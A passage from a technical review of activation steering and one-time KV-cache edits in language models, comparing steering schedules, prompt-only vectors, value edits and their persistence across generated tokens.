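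Wei and colleagues reduced the damage by generating several candidates for each passage and rejecting those that a second classifier flagged as degenerate. With a context of 100 passages, this cut the degenerate share by a factor of two to three, and the improvement lasted to the end of the longest runs. It came at a cost, since the correlation with the target in the 529-passage runs fell from 0.96 to 0.79. (The program also picked the candidate closest to the target intensity, which is why both figures compare well with the 0.80 for ordinary steering.)

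### Choosing which tokens to steer

Continued steering causes side effects partly because the vector acts at many tokens where the target behaviour cannot be expressed. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* shows this with verb tense. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to copy "It is snowing." after a prompt with examples of sentences followed by exact copies. The researchers added a past-tense vector at different positions.

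| Where they added the vector | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens of the sentence in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Only the last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| The final token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| The newest token at every generation step | It was a day… |
| The generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| The generated verb tokens | It is snowing. |

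The injection works at "It" because the model predicts the next word from its state at that token. An injection at "is" comes too late, because the model has already chosen the tense. Steering at every step also changes "is" to "was", but the vector keeps acting after the tense is settled, and the model stops copying the sentence. With a single injection at "It", the model then gets "snowing" from the context.

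This small comparison covered two tenses, with three examples for each of two tasks. In the second task, rewriting a sentence in another tense, no injection into the prompt worked. Steering during generation worked better in both tasks, but late or prolonged steering could change the topic or break the text.

Steering at every step can change the topic without affecting the main score. When the researchers steered the model towards the present tense in this way, three differently worded requests for a random sentence all produced a sentence about a 25-year-old student or vegetarian. These counted as successes on the main score because the tense was right and the text was fluent. Steered and unsteered sentences scored 0.56 for similarity in meaning in this open-ended task, compared with 0.69 for copying and 0.77 for rewriting. A persistent vector seems to have fewer side effects when the task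 is tightly constrained.

With steering vectors of length one, the best coefficients were 5–25 for Llama and 100–250 for Qwen, whose states have larger norms. They tended to be larger in deeper layers. A coefficient that safely changes one verb could be too strong for a whole paragraph, because steering a single verb ends before side effects can develop.

### Lowering the coefficient over time

If the position of the important choice is unknown but probably early, a program can start with a large coefficient and reduce it. Scalena and colleagues reduced it linearly over the length of the response. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, reduced it much faster for mathematical reasoning in Gemma 2 models. The vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's states into many features, only a few of which are active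 at once. Xie looked for features that became prominent when the prompt contained worked solutions and steered with one of them.

At generation step t, starting from zero, the coefficient is

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

where α is the initial coefficient, ω sets how soon the decline starts and k how steep it is. After adding the vector, the program typically rescales the state to its original length. The table shows the coefficient for α = 400 and ω = 0.5, the values in Xie's comparison of different declines.

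| Step t | k = 0 (constant) | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 400 | 267 | 119 | 79 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 400 | 133 | 15 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 400 | 80 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

With k = 3, the first step accounts for 62% of the sum of all coefficients, however long the response is. With k = 4, it accounts for 76%. Steering with a steeply declining coefficient is therefore close to steering only the first few tokens.

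Constant steering with large coefficients failed. With a coefficient of 600, Gemma 2 2B repeated the word "Since", while a coefficient of 200 preserved some accuracy but still did poorly. The rescaling may help explain this repetition. If the added vector is ten times as long as the state and at right angles to it, the rescaled state has a cosine of 0.995 with the vector. Almost nothing of the original state remains, so the model is likely to predict the same word at every step. If the coefficient declines quickly, later states keep most of their original content.

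Slow declines (k = 1 and k = 2) gave lower accuracy than steeper ones. The best value of k was 3 on GSM8K and 4 on SVAMP, another set of maths problems. On GSM8K, decaying steering raised the share of answers containing the correct number from 5.8% to 18.9% for Gemma 2 2B and from 22.4% to 52.2% for the 9B model. This measure is lenient because the correct number could appear anywhere in the output.

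Most of this gain seems to come from the first word. When Xie supplied "Since" to the smaller model without steering, it reached 18.4%, almost the same as with the vector. Supplying "to" to the larger model gave 51.6%. After the first few tokens, the steering effect was therefore probably carried by the text already generated. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt did considerably better than either method, reaching 27.3% on the smaller model and 69.7% on the larger one.

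Lowering the coefficient can make sense even though steering effects fade, because the fading occurs after an injection ends. The immediate effect of a new injection need not be any weaker late in a response. Xie wanted the vector to start the model on a chain of reasoning and then leave the rest to what the model had learned in training. Once the opening words have started that chain, further strong injections bring little benefit and can cause loops. Zhu and Zhu report a similar trade-off across four models and five tasks, where a short initial injection often kept much of the control of full steering with less loss of general ability.

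A declining coefficient makes persistence harder to measure, because a behaviour may weaken late in the response only because the coefficient is smaller. A behaviour that stays strong as the coefficient falls is evidence of persistence only if the researcher can separate the effect of the text already generated from the effect of the remaining injections.

The schedule also suits some behaviours better than others. Xie kept the coefficient constant for instructions about format. Steering Gemma 2 9B with a difference of average activations made it write only in lowercase in 95.6% of cases, compared with 80.0% for a written instruction. The model can break a lowercase rule at any word, just as Vitenko's model can return to expressing doubt at any paragraph break. A worked solution, by contrast, needs a good start, after which each step leads to the next.

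## Steering only the prompt or the first tokens

Xie's steepest schedules applied most of their steering in the first few steps. Other schedules stop steering completely after that, or even before the response begins. Any remaining effect then comes through the cache or the text.

### Activation addition on GPT-2 XL

The 2023 method of Turner and colleagues subtracts the states of two contrasting prompts token by token and adds the differences to the states at the start of the user's prompt. For example, the contrasting prompts "Anger" and "Calm" each take up two tokens after an automatic start marker. The marker is the same in both, so its difference is zero. If the user's prompt is "I think you're", the vector changes only the states at "I" and "think".

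Injecting the vector at later prompt positions steered the output more strongly, but changing the last position reliably broke the syntax. One suggested explanation is that the model then has to write a word before it can take in the vector through attention.

In one test of the later text, GPT-2 XL wrote 40-token continuations while steered with a wedding vector. At the best layer, over 90% of them mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. A continuation counted if it contained one wedding word anywhere, so the test doesn't show whether the topic lasted to the 40th token. The sampling settings also penalised repeated words, which makes early mentions of a topic less likely to lead to more.

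Another of their tests gives better evidence about persistence because it effectively measures the influence carried through the cache. They ran GPT-2 XL over sentences from web pages, added the wedding vector at the front, and scored only the predictions at positions they had not modified. The words were fixed, so any change had to come through attention to the steered positions. Perplexity fell by 12.5% on wedding-related sentences and by 0.6% on unrelated ones. Putting the word "weddings" before each sentence instead lowered perplexity by a similar amount on the related sentences (11.0%) but raised it by 13.2% on the unrelated ones.

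The gain was concentrated in a few words. Across 500 documents, "bride" became about five times as likely on average and "wedding" nearly three times, while the probabilities of most words barely changed. A cached signal can therefore matter for a few related words while barely changing the average over all tokens. Vitenko's finding that the cache hardly changed later tokens is compatible with this. However, Turner and colleagues scored single sentences and did not break the result down by distance.

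### One steered step on Mistral 7B

Scalena and colleagues compared steering schedules over whole responses. One schedule added the steering vector only at the first generation step, a second added it at every step, and a third lowered the coefficient linearly to zero. Coefficients ranged from −1 to 4. They steered Mistral 7B towards answers in Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese, towards safe or unsafe answers, and towards formal or informal style. Automatic classifiers scored the outputs.

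First-step steering worked well only for safe and formal answers, which the model produces by default. Its success rate for the languages was close to zero. The English answer described earlier, "Due to the arid climate", was one of these failures. Constant steering changed the language easily, but large coefficients made the text worse. At a coefficient of 4, the model wrote Italian words that made no sense together. At the same coefficient, the declining schedule kept most of the steering effect and did less damage to the text.

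The measure of damage is easy to misread when steering is brief. It measures how much less likely an answer becomes under the steered model, using an answer that the model wrote after seeing worked examples in the prompt. In the Italian example, the extra perplexity was 26.75 for first-step steering, 2.57 for constant steering and 2.33 for the declining schedule, all at a coefficient of 1. The high number means that the model still gave the Italian answer a low probability after one steered step, not that "Due to the arid climate" is bad English.

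### A coefficient recomputed at every step

To avoid tuning a coefficient for each property, Scalena and colleagues also tried computing it from the model's predictions. At each step i, the program runs the model on the text so far, once without steering and once with a coefficient of 2. It keeps the most likely tokens from each run, up to a combined probability of about 0.4 or 0.5, merges the two lists, and rescales both sets of probabilities to sum to one. Call the results p₀ (unsteered) and p₂ (steered). The coefficient for this step is then

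KL = Σ_w p₀(w) · log [p₀(w) / p₂(w)]

α_i = min(KL, 2)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they move apart.

Suppose that at the first step the unsteered model gives "Two" a 90% probability and "Due" 10%, and strong steering reverses these probabilities. The KL is 1.76, so the program steers strongly. A few words later the text reads "Due tipi di", and the unsteered model already gives the next Italian word a 95% probability, against 5% for an English one. Strong steering changes these to 98% and 2%. The KL is only 0.016, so the program hardly steers.

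In the experiments, α usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. For languages, it dropped once the model had written a few complete words in the target language, and for unsafe answers, once the model had begun to comply. When Scalena and colleagues combined a language with unsafe or informal style, this schedule gave the best balance of control and fluency in most cases.

A low α means that further steering would change little, because the unsteered model already predicts words with the wanted property. The falling curve of α therefore indicates nearly the opposite of decay in the steering effect. If the earlier steering wore off and the model drifted back towards English, p₀ and p₂ would separate again and α would rise. α can also be low because the next word is certain either way, as in the middle of a name, so the curve has to be read together with the output. Since p₀ comes from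 an unsteered model reading the same text, the low values also suggest that the text itself sustains the effect, but only if the program computes p₀ from a clean cache.

The rule can restart steering whenever the model drifts from the target behavior, so its success doesn't prove that steering only the first few tokens would have worked as well.

### One token or five

Zhu and Zhu stopped steering early and got much better results than first-step steering had produced on Mistral. They tested Qwen3 (1.7B and 14B parameters) and OLMo 3 (7B and 32B). Steering began at the last prompt token and covered one position, five positions or the whole response. They tried both adding the steering vector to the hidden state and COAST, a method that rotates the hidden state to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the state's length.

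Three of the five tasks tested the content or tone of a response, namely refusing harmful requests, sounding positive and being polite. The other two tested the format of the final answer to a maths problem. For each model, task and method, the researchers tried nine layers and several strengths on 50 examples. For addition, the strengths were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the state vectors. They kept the combination that produced the most of the wanted behaviour while retaining at least 80% of the unsteered score on a general test.

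Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and harmed general ability less. Five tokens usually gave more control than one but reduced general ability somewhat more. On OLMo 3 7B, steering beyond a short prefix improved safety modestly but lowered scores on the general test by a larger amount. Zhu and Zhu also compared short prefixes with linear decay, exponential decay, the KL rule of Scalena and colleagues, and a rule that uses a classifier to adjust the steering coefficient. Several of these methods gave more control than short prefixes on some tasks, but none was consistently better on both control and general ability.

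The formatting tasks are the best evidence that a brief injection can have a late effect. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens of solution and had to end with a line that gave the answer either in a LaTeX box or in plain text. A judge model counted only the last line, so a correctly formatted answer earlier in the solution didn't qualify. To build the vector, Zhu and Zhu took the state at the last prompt token for problems with a formatting instruction and subtracted the state for the same problems without it. Adding the vector at that token therefore roughly reproduces the effect the instruction would have had on that state.

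### Matching an added instruction

Zhu and Zhu also asked when a steered token can have the same effect on attention as an extra token in the prompt. They consider one attention head in one layer, read by one later token with query q. Let t be the last prompt token and p an added instruction token. Each has an attention weight before normalization, a = exp(q·k / √d), and a value v. Let A be the total weight of the other tokens and R the sum of their values, each multiplied by its weight. With the instruction present, the head's output is

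(R + a_t·v_t + a_p·v_p) / (A + a_t + a_p)

To get the same output without p, the steered token has to do the work of both:

new weight = a_t + a_p

new value = (a_t·v_t + a_p·v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

If a_t is 1 and a_p is 3, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value that is one quarter its own and three quarters the instruction's. Moving the state of t three quarters of the way towards that of p produces this value. The weight then needs a separate correction. This is possible if some direction z changes the attention score without changing the value, or in symbols

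W_V z = 0 and (W_Q h)·(W_K z) ≠ 0

where h is the state of the later token and W_Q, W_K and W_V are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. The theorem states that under this condition a displacement r exists that makes the two outputs exactly equal. The condition is mild, because W_V maps thousands of numbers to many fewer and so has many directions that it sends to zero.

The theorem's main restriction is that it holds the states fixed. The displacement depends on the reading token's query. A token with a different query might give the instruction a weight of 1 instead of 3, and the right mixture would be half and half. The match holds under any change to the query outside two particular directions, and along those the error grows at most in proportion to the distance. Using more instruction tokens or steering more positions adds directions in which the match can fail. In OLMo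 3 7B, the error grew with distance and tended to grow with the number of tokens.

Matching is harder in a real model, where one displacement has to work for every head in a layer at once and an exact solution may not exist. Zhu and Zhu steered with vectors computed from ordinary averages, which pointed only partly in the same direction as the constructed ones. The theorem makes it plausible that one steered token can work like a short instruction, but it doesn't establish that this mechanism produced the steered responses in their experiments.

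It also suggests a limit on how long the effect lasts. In the formulas above, A grows as the response gets longer, while a_t + a_p stays the same for a given query. A steered token that matches an instruction would therefore be diluted in the same way as the instruction.

### Trading duration for strength

If steering many positions weakly is equivalent to steering one position strongly, the required strength follows from the attention weights. Adding λr at a set of positions S changes their values by λW_V r each. As long as the attention weights stay the same, the head's output changes by

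λ · (Σ_{i∈S} a_i) · W_V r / (total weight)

Adding βr at a single position j changes it by β · a_j · W_V r / (total weight). The two are equal when

β* = λ · Σ_{i∈S} a_i / a_j

If all positions receive equal attention, steering one position at a strength of 12.8 has the same effect as steering 128 positions at 0.1. The single position needs a strength of 3.3 if it receives four times as much attention as each of the others, and about 51 if it receives a quarter as much.

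Zhu and Zhu tested steering 128 positions at strength 0.1 on 100 harmful requests. Of the single-position strengths they tried, β* gave the attention output closest to that of steering all 128 positions. The match is only approximate when r changes the attention scores as well as the values. This may matter little for refusal, since Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors work mainly through values.

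A more serious problem is that the derivation omits the rescaling that many models apply to states before computing keys and values. Suppose the strengths are multiples of the state's length and the vector is at right angles to the state. After rescaling, the vector makes up ρ / √(1 + ρ²) of the state, where ρ is the relative strength. At a strength of 0.1, this is 0.0995 per position, or 12.7 over 128 positions. At a strength of 12.8, it is 0.997, and it cannot exceed 1 at any strength. In such a model, one position could supply only about 8% of what the 128 positions supply together, unless it also received more attention.

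The rule also covers only the effects that reach later tokens through attention, so steering an earlier position at any strength cannot exactly reproduce the immediate effect of steering the newest token.

Behavioural results agree with the rule's direction but don't test its exact value. *A Coin Flip Per Token* steered random subsets of tokens to reduce toxicity or to express emotions. Steering a fraction of the tokens recovered most of the effect of steering all of them, and the best strength rose as that fraction fell. In Zhu and Zhu's experiments, greater strength partly made up for a shorter prefix. They chose each strength by its effect on behaviour and ability instead of using β*, because matching full steering exactly might also reproduce its harm.

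### Vectors trained for prompt-only use

Bao and colleagues trained vectors to affect tokens far from where they are added, which a difference of averages isn't designed to do. They gave the model an instruction and a response that mentions a chosen concept, added the vector at only a few prompt tokens, and adjusted the vector and its coefficient to make the response more likely. Because the response's words are fixed during training and its tokens receive no vector, the vector can make words after the first more likely only through the cache. Training therefore favors vectors whose effects through the cache reach the whole response.

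The concept score runs from 0 to 2 and measures how well a free response to a new instruction includes the concept. The overall score combines the concept score with the response's relevance and fluency. The table gives the best concept score, then the best overall score, for ten concepts per model.

| Steered positions | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt and response tokens | 0.97 / 0.65 | 1.17 / 0.86 | 1.27 / 0.93 |
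| All prompt tokens | 1.12 / 0.54 | 1.41 / 0.71 | 1.58 / 0.88 |
| First two prompt tokens | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.91 |
| Last two prompt tokens | 0.82 / 0.68 | 0.94 / 0.71 | 1.28 / 1.11 |
| First two and last two | 0.82 / 0.70 | 1.14 / 0.92 | 1.33 / 1.16 |

Steering only the first two tokens has no useful immediate effect, but it produced 71–79% of the concept score of steering all tokens. The concept must have entered these responses through attention to the steered tokens, although the generated text could have sustained it afterward. Steering the whole prompt produced more of the concept than steering the prompt and response together, but it reduced relevance and fluency.

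The same ranking held in larger tests with 500 concepts for the Gemma models and 100 for Qwen. With the simpler of two training objectives, steering four prompt tokens gave overall scores of 0.758, 0.859 and 1.049 on the three models, while steering all tokens gave 0.736, 0.821 and 0.919. The scores cover whole responses, so they don't show whether the concept appeared late or only in the first sentence.

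The prompts in the table's experiment averaged only 13 to 21 tokens, so four steered tokens made up 19–31% of them. Bao and colleagues also tried maths problems with prompts of around 1,000 tokens, where four tokens are 0.4%. Steering four tokens then gave an overall score of only 0.36 for Gemma 2B and 0.49 for Gemma 9B, well below the 0.66 and 0.64 from steering every token, as dilution would predict. But for Qwen 32B it scored 1.04, against 0.75 for steering every token. Written instructions at the front of the prompt also kept working in all three models, with scores of 1.03 to 1.47. So tokens that make up a small share of the context can still have a strong effect, and larger models may be better at finding the few that matter.

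Prompt-only steering also reduced accuracy on these problems much less than steering all tokens did. The Qwen model solved 97% of them without steering, 78.2% with four prompt tokens steered and 6.6% with all tokens steered.

Bao and colleagues argue that ordinary vectors, including differences of averages, cannot simply be moved to a few prompt tokens, because the best directions for the two uses differ and the coefficient needs retuning. Zhu and Zhu succeeded with differences of averages at a single token, and their setup may explain why. They tuned the coefficient and took their averages at the last prompt token, where they also added the vector. Their behaviours were also broader. A response can be polite throughout, while Bao and colleagues wanted responses to unrelated questions to mention things like programming constructs.

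### Which behaviours sustain themselves

A behaviour sustains itself if its presence in the text so far makes more of it likely. A simple model shows how this affects the persistence of a brief injection. Suppose each sentence either shows the behaviour or doesn't. The next sentence shows it with probability p if the current one does, and with probability q if it doesn't. Compare a response whose first sentence shows the behaviour with one whose first sentence doesn't. After k more sentences, their chances of showing it differ by

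(p − q)^k

The table uses invented probabilities for three kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | p | q | Ten sentences later, if present at first | If absent at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in Italian | 0.99 | 0.001 | 90% | 1% |
| Mentioning a topic | 0.60 | 0.05 | 11% | 11% |
| Being polite (a default) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 98% | 98% |

A response that starts in Italian continues in Italian, so whatever made it start that way still has a large effect ten sentences later, whereas a passing topic fades. Politeness is also still present after ten sentences, but not because of steering, since the response would have become polite anyway.

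Refusals, like the output language, persist once begun. In an example from Zhu and Zhu, steering one token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then refused a request for drug synthesis without further steering. A text with that opening would be unlikely to continue with synthesis instructions. Worked solutions also persist once begun, but self-doubt in reasoning does not.

Results on verb tense show another way an early injection can affect later text. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, injecting the vector into the prompt worked when the model copied a sentence but not when it rewrote one, probably because copying requires attention to the verbs that carry the vector.

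### Why one steered step failed for language

First-step steering had near-zero success on Mistral, even though language sustains itself so well. The simplest explanation is that a single token was not enough to start the behaviour. "Sorry" commits a response to refusing, but "Due" can begin an English sentence as well as an Italian one. The KL rule supports this explanation, since α fell only after several complete words. The explanation also fits the failure of first-step steering for unsafe answers, because compliance probably sustains itself once it is under way but usually takes more than one word to begin.

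The ambiguity of "Due" cannot fully explain why first-step steering failed, because it also failed for Chinese, and a Chinese character rarely looks like the start of an English sentence. Either the first token often stayed English, or the model returned to English after one Chinese token. Scoring the first token separately would show which happened.

Default behaviour explains some of the contrast between the papers. Safe and formal answers survived first-step steering on Mistral because the model already tended to give them. Several of Zhu and Zhu's tasks, including politeness and boxed answers, also match the model's defaults. But defaults can't explain all of their success, because these models seem to box their results by default, and brief steering toward plain answers still controlled the format better than a written instruction did.

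The coefficient may also matter. Scalena and colleagues used up to 4 times a raw difference of activations, while Zhu and Zhu could choose a vector ten times as long as the state. These units don't convert into each other, but the maximums in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* show that a single injection can tolerate a large coefficient, so first-step steering might have worked better on Mistral with a much larger one.

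The injection site is a less likely cause. Both papers steer the position that produces the first response token. Scalena and colleagues changed the attention heads in every layer, which alters more of the cache than Zhu and Zhu's injection at one layer, so if the injection site were the cause, their effect should have lasted longer. The difference in models could still be the cause. Zhu and Zhu's results hold across two model families and a wide range of sizes, but neither family includes Mistral.

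An experiment could settle most of this by steering one model towards Italian, refusal and plain answers for 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 tokens, with the coefficient tuned separately each time. If the failure came from steering too few tokens, Italian output should go from rare to common once the steered tokens include a few unambiguously Italian words.

### Cache or text after steering stops

For refusals, the generated text is an obvious carrier of the steering effect. It is harder to explain how the effect reaches the format of a final answer, because hundreds of words of algebra can separate the answer from the steered token without containing any sign of that format. Zhu and Zhu don't establish what carries the effect.

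The words could still be responsible, because a model that reasons at length may begin by restating its task, including how to present the answer, and then attend to that sentence at the end. Searching the reasoning for such statements would be a quick check. The last line could instead depend on the altered cache at the steered token, which the model may attend to when needed, as it does with a formatting instruction. The wedding experiment on GPT-2 XL makes this plausible, since a cached signal there had its largest effect on the words it concerned. Regenerating the final line from a clean cache, as suggested earlier, would distinguish these explanations.

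*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) offers some evidence against the idea that the model quickly turns an injection into a self-sustaining state. Its experiments added a vector at one layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one, leaving in place any other changes made by the layers in between. In all 14 cases, on word tasks with a Qwen and a Llama model, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of it survived only when the subtraction came from layers 22–24 onward in Qwen and 18–25 onward in Llama. Before that point, the answer still depended on the added vector itself. These results concern the layers above an injection, not later tokens. If a lasting state does form, it probably forms in the upper layers or builds up over several tokens.

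## One-time edits to the KV cache

Another way to steer a model is to edit its KV cache once, after the model has processed the prompt. The edit affects later tokens only through attention, so it shows how much of a steering effect the cache can carry.

### What a key edit and a value edit change

After a residual injection, the layers above it determine how the cached entries change. A cache edit sets the change in every layer directly. Belitsky and colleagues edit the stored key K and value V of one token like this:

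K* = K + c_k S_k

V* = V + c_v S_v

S_k and S_v are steering vectors for keys and values, and c_k and c_v are their coefficients. Each layer has its own pair of vectors.

The key edit multiplies the token's attention weight, before normalization, by

exp(c_k · q·S_k / √d)

where q is the query of the later token. The same edit can therefore attract attention from one later token and repel it from another. The value edit leaves the attention weights alone. If the token's normalized weight is w, the edit adds

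w · c_v · S_v

to the head's output. Suppose the edited token receives 1% of the attention. A key edit that multiplies its weight by 10 raises its share to 9%. A value edit with c_v = 6 adds only 0.06 S_v to the output, which helps explain why value coefficients tend to be well above 1. Steering the residual stream generally changes the key and the value together, as in the matching argument of Zhu and Zhu, while a cache edit can set them separately.

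*DISCO* (2025) proves that adding the same vector to every key in an attention head changes nothing, because all the scores shift by the same amount and the normalization cancels the shift. A key edit therefore works only if it differs between positions. Adding the same vector to every value shifts the head's output by exactly that vector, because the attention weights sum to one. A value edit at every position would therefore not be diluted, but a one-time edit covers only the prompt, so its contribution shrinks as the prompt's share of attention falls.

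### Inducing reasoning with a single edit

Belitsky and colleagues used cache edits to make small models reason before answering. They built pairs of prompts with the same worked examples and final question. The examples in one prompt included reasoning steps, mostly written by GPT-4o, while those in the other gave only the final answers. The steering vectors are the differences in keys and in values between the two prompts at the last token, averaged over 100 to 400 pairs.

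They edit the cache at the last prompt token too. The pass that stores this token's keys and values also predicts the first word of the response, so an edit made afterwards would not affect that word. They therefore append a neutral token, such as a newline. The model processes this token after the edit, so it attends to the changed entries when it predicts the first word.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B when it always picked the most likely token. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. The last column gives the average response length without and with the cache edit.

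| Benchmark | No steering | "Let's think step by step" | Residual steering at every step | One cache edit | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 74.32% | 77.13% | 74.23% | 79.27% | 190 → 301 |
| GSM8K | 68.54% | 71.57% | 68.38% | 67.17% | 171 → 179 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.27% | 72.56% | 69.12% | 72.32% | 105 → 251 |
| PIQA | 69.42% | 76.93% | 72.31% | 73.34% | 175 → 407 |

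Across six models and four benchmarks, the one-time cache edit raised accuracy in 20 of 24 cases. It beat residual steering in 19 cases and the step-by-step prompt in 13. When the models sampled their answers instead, the edit helped in only 14 of 24 cases, and for one of the six models on GSM8K. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gained 4.6 percentage points on difficult science questions and 7.4 on competition maths problems.

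Response length shows the change in behaviour more clearly than accuracy does, since longer reasoning can still end in a wrong answer. On ARC-Challenge, the smallest model went from 22 tokens per answer to 315. Lengths barely changed on GSM8K. Belitsky and colleagues think this is because the models already reason through such problems without being told to. Weaker edits may also have contributed, because the value coefficients were 1 to 3 on GSM8K and 4 to 10 on the other benchmarks.

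A longer response does not show that the edit was still affecting the model by the end of the response. In one example, the unedited model began "The correct answer is B", and the edited model began "To understand why 16 of the plants did not survive". An opening like the second leads to an explanation whatever the cache contains. Belitsky and colleagues did not measure the effect by token position. Separating the effect of the edited cache from that of the text already generated would require continuing the edited model's opening with an unedited cache.

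Their experiment on reasoning styles is weak evidence about later tokens. They built a vector for each of five styles and tested it on 20 questions with the smallest model. Numbered steps appeared as intended in 95% of answers, but a style that puts premises in square brackets appeared in only 15%. Most answers steered toward that style opened with a bracketed word or phrase, as in "[Farms] in Wyoming were", but lacked the rest of the structure. The effect seems to have faded after the first words. However, the vector came from the position just before an answer begins, so it may have captured mainly how such answers open.

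### Editing only the values

Although the method allows key edits, Belitsky and colleagues set the key coefficient to zero in almost all of their benchmark runs. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) suggests why key edits are difficult. Many models encode word order by rotating each key through angles that depend on its position. In the usual scheme, the fastest-turning part of the key rotates by about 57 degrees per token, so in that part, a difference measured three tokens away points in nearly the opposite direction. Values are not rotated. When Pustovit edited keys as well as values, only 27% of the outputs remained coherent at a coefficient of 1.

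The value-only version used 30 pairs of code examples. The two examples in each pair had the same structure and variable names, but only one checked its inputs and handled errors. Pustovit subtracted the stored values of the careless code from those of the careful code and added α times the difference to the values in a fresh cache. The score is the number of defensive coding patterns, from 0 to 9, averaged over 15 programming tasks. Coherence is the share of outputs with valid syntax.

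| α | Score, Qwen3 8B | Score, Llama 3.1 8B | Coherence, Qwen3 8B | Coherence, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.47 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.87 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 2.47 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2.33 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.93 | 20% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 27% | 93% |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 27% |

Putting the examples in the prompt as text worked better, scoring 3.67 and 3.80. The value edit could also interfere with other information in the cache. When the cache contained facts needed to answer questions, a separate edit for formal style left Qwen's accuracy at 72–73% up to α = 0.7 but cut it to 40.5% at α = 2.

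Pustovit then edited only some layers, using the best coefficient for each model.

| Edited layers | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| All | 1.93 | 2.47 |
| Lowest third | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Middle third | 1.93 | 2.27 |
| Top third | 0.67 | 1.47 |

Editing the middle third of the layers accounted for all of the gain in Qwen and 80% of it in Llama, while editing the top third had almost no effect. This agrees with the layer-skipping experiments of Csordás and colleagues, in which most layers in the upper half mattered little for later tokens. The gain is also unlikely to come from a general disturbance, since edits with the same coefficient in the top third changed so little.

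The exact scores are less reliable than the overall trend. With 15 tasks, one extra pattern in a single program raises the average by 0.07, which equals the difference between Qwen's unedited score and its score with the top third edited. In a separate test with the same coefficients, editing all layers gave scores of only 1.27 for Qwen and 1.87 for Llama.

### Scaling the values of an instruction

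A program can also multiply stored values instead of adding a vector to them. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, did this for prompts in which the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions, such as to answer in different languages. Multiplying a token's value by a factor f changes its contribution from w·V to

w · (f·V) = (f·w) · V

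which is the same as multiplying its attention weight by f without taking attention from other tokens. By default, they multiplied the values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's conflicting instruction by 0.25. They did this once, after the prefill, in the heads where the user's instruction contributed more to the first response token.

On one set of conflicts, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system instruction in 6.6% of cases without the edit and 85.6% with it. Stressing the instruction with an extra sentence in the system message raised the rate only to 10.8%. Zeng and colleagues also tested a method that rescales attention weights at every step. It reached 58–79% across their settings and was below the one-time edit in each, so renewing the intervention at every step brought no advantage here.

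These effects are large, but unlike a steering vector, the edit weakens the competing instruction as well as strengthening the desired one, and it amplifies information already in the prompt. The scores also cover whole responses. A response that starts in the required language is likely to continue in it, so the edit may have been needed only for the first few words.

### Do one-time edits avoid amplification?

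Belitsky and colleagues argue that residual steering can compound across layers and tokens but a cache edit cannot, because the edited entries are fixed and never pass through the network again. This is true of the edited token but not of the tokens that attend to it.

The next token attends to the edited value in layer 1, which changes its state. In layer 2, this changed state produces a different query and attends to a second edited value, and the same happens in each layer above. Suppose each edit adds an amount e to the state, and each layer also enlarges the existing change by a fraction g. After L layers, the total change is

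e · [(1 + g)^L − 1] / g

With 32 layers and g = 5%, the total is 75e, compared with 32e if the changes only added up. If each layer instead shrinks the existing change by 5%, the total is 16e. Whether the change compounds therefore depends on how the layers respond to it, as with residual steering.

The new token's changed keys and values then carry the edit's effect to later tokens. The words generated under the edit also influence the rest of the response, even if no later token attends to the edited position.

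A one-time edit avoids a new injection at every step, but residual steering can also stop after a single token, as in Zhu and Zhu's experiments. Belitsky and colleagues compared one cache edit with residual steering at every generated token, so their comparison changes both the location and the schedule of the intervention. The greater stability they report could come entirely from the schedule.

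One-time edits can also cause collapse. In the experiment on reasoning styles, one vector made every answer begin with "Strategy:", and about half of them then repeated the word in a loop. Qwen's coherence in the value-only experiment fell from 100% to 20% when the coefficient rose from 2 to 3. Zeng and colleagues found that editing all heads instead of only the selected ones raised the collapse rate from 0.02% to 0.29%, with almost no gain in accuracy.

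The evidence for stability is also weaker than it looks. Belitsky and colleagues varied the coefficients for Llama 3.2 1B on ARC-Challenge, where the unedited model scored 53.7%. Accuracy peaked at 55.0% with a value coefficient of 6, but fell below 52%, worse than with no edit, when the coefficient exceeded 8. With key coefficients between 0 and 0.4, the best result was 56.4%. These changes are small, but so is the benefit of the edit on this benchmark.

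Teacher forcing could directly test whether the signal amplifies through the cache. A researcher could run the model over the same response with an edited and a clean cache, and measure how much the keys and values stored for the response tokens differ. If the difference grew with distance from the edit, the signal would be amplifying through the cache. If it shrank while freely generated responses still drifted further apart, the generated text would be causing the drift.

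### Asking about an injection from an earlier turn

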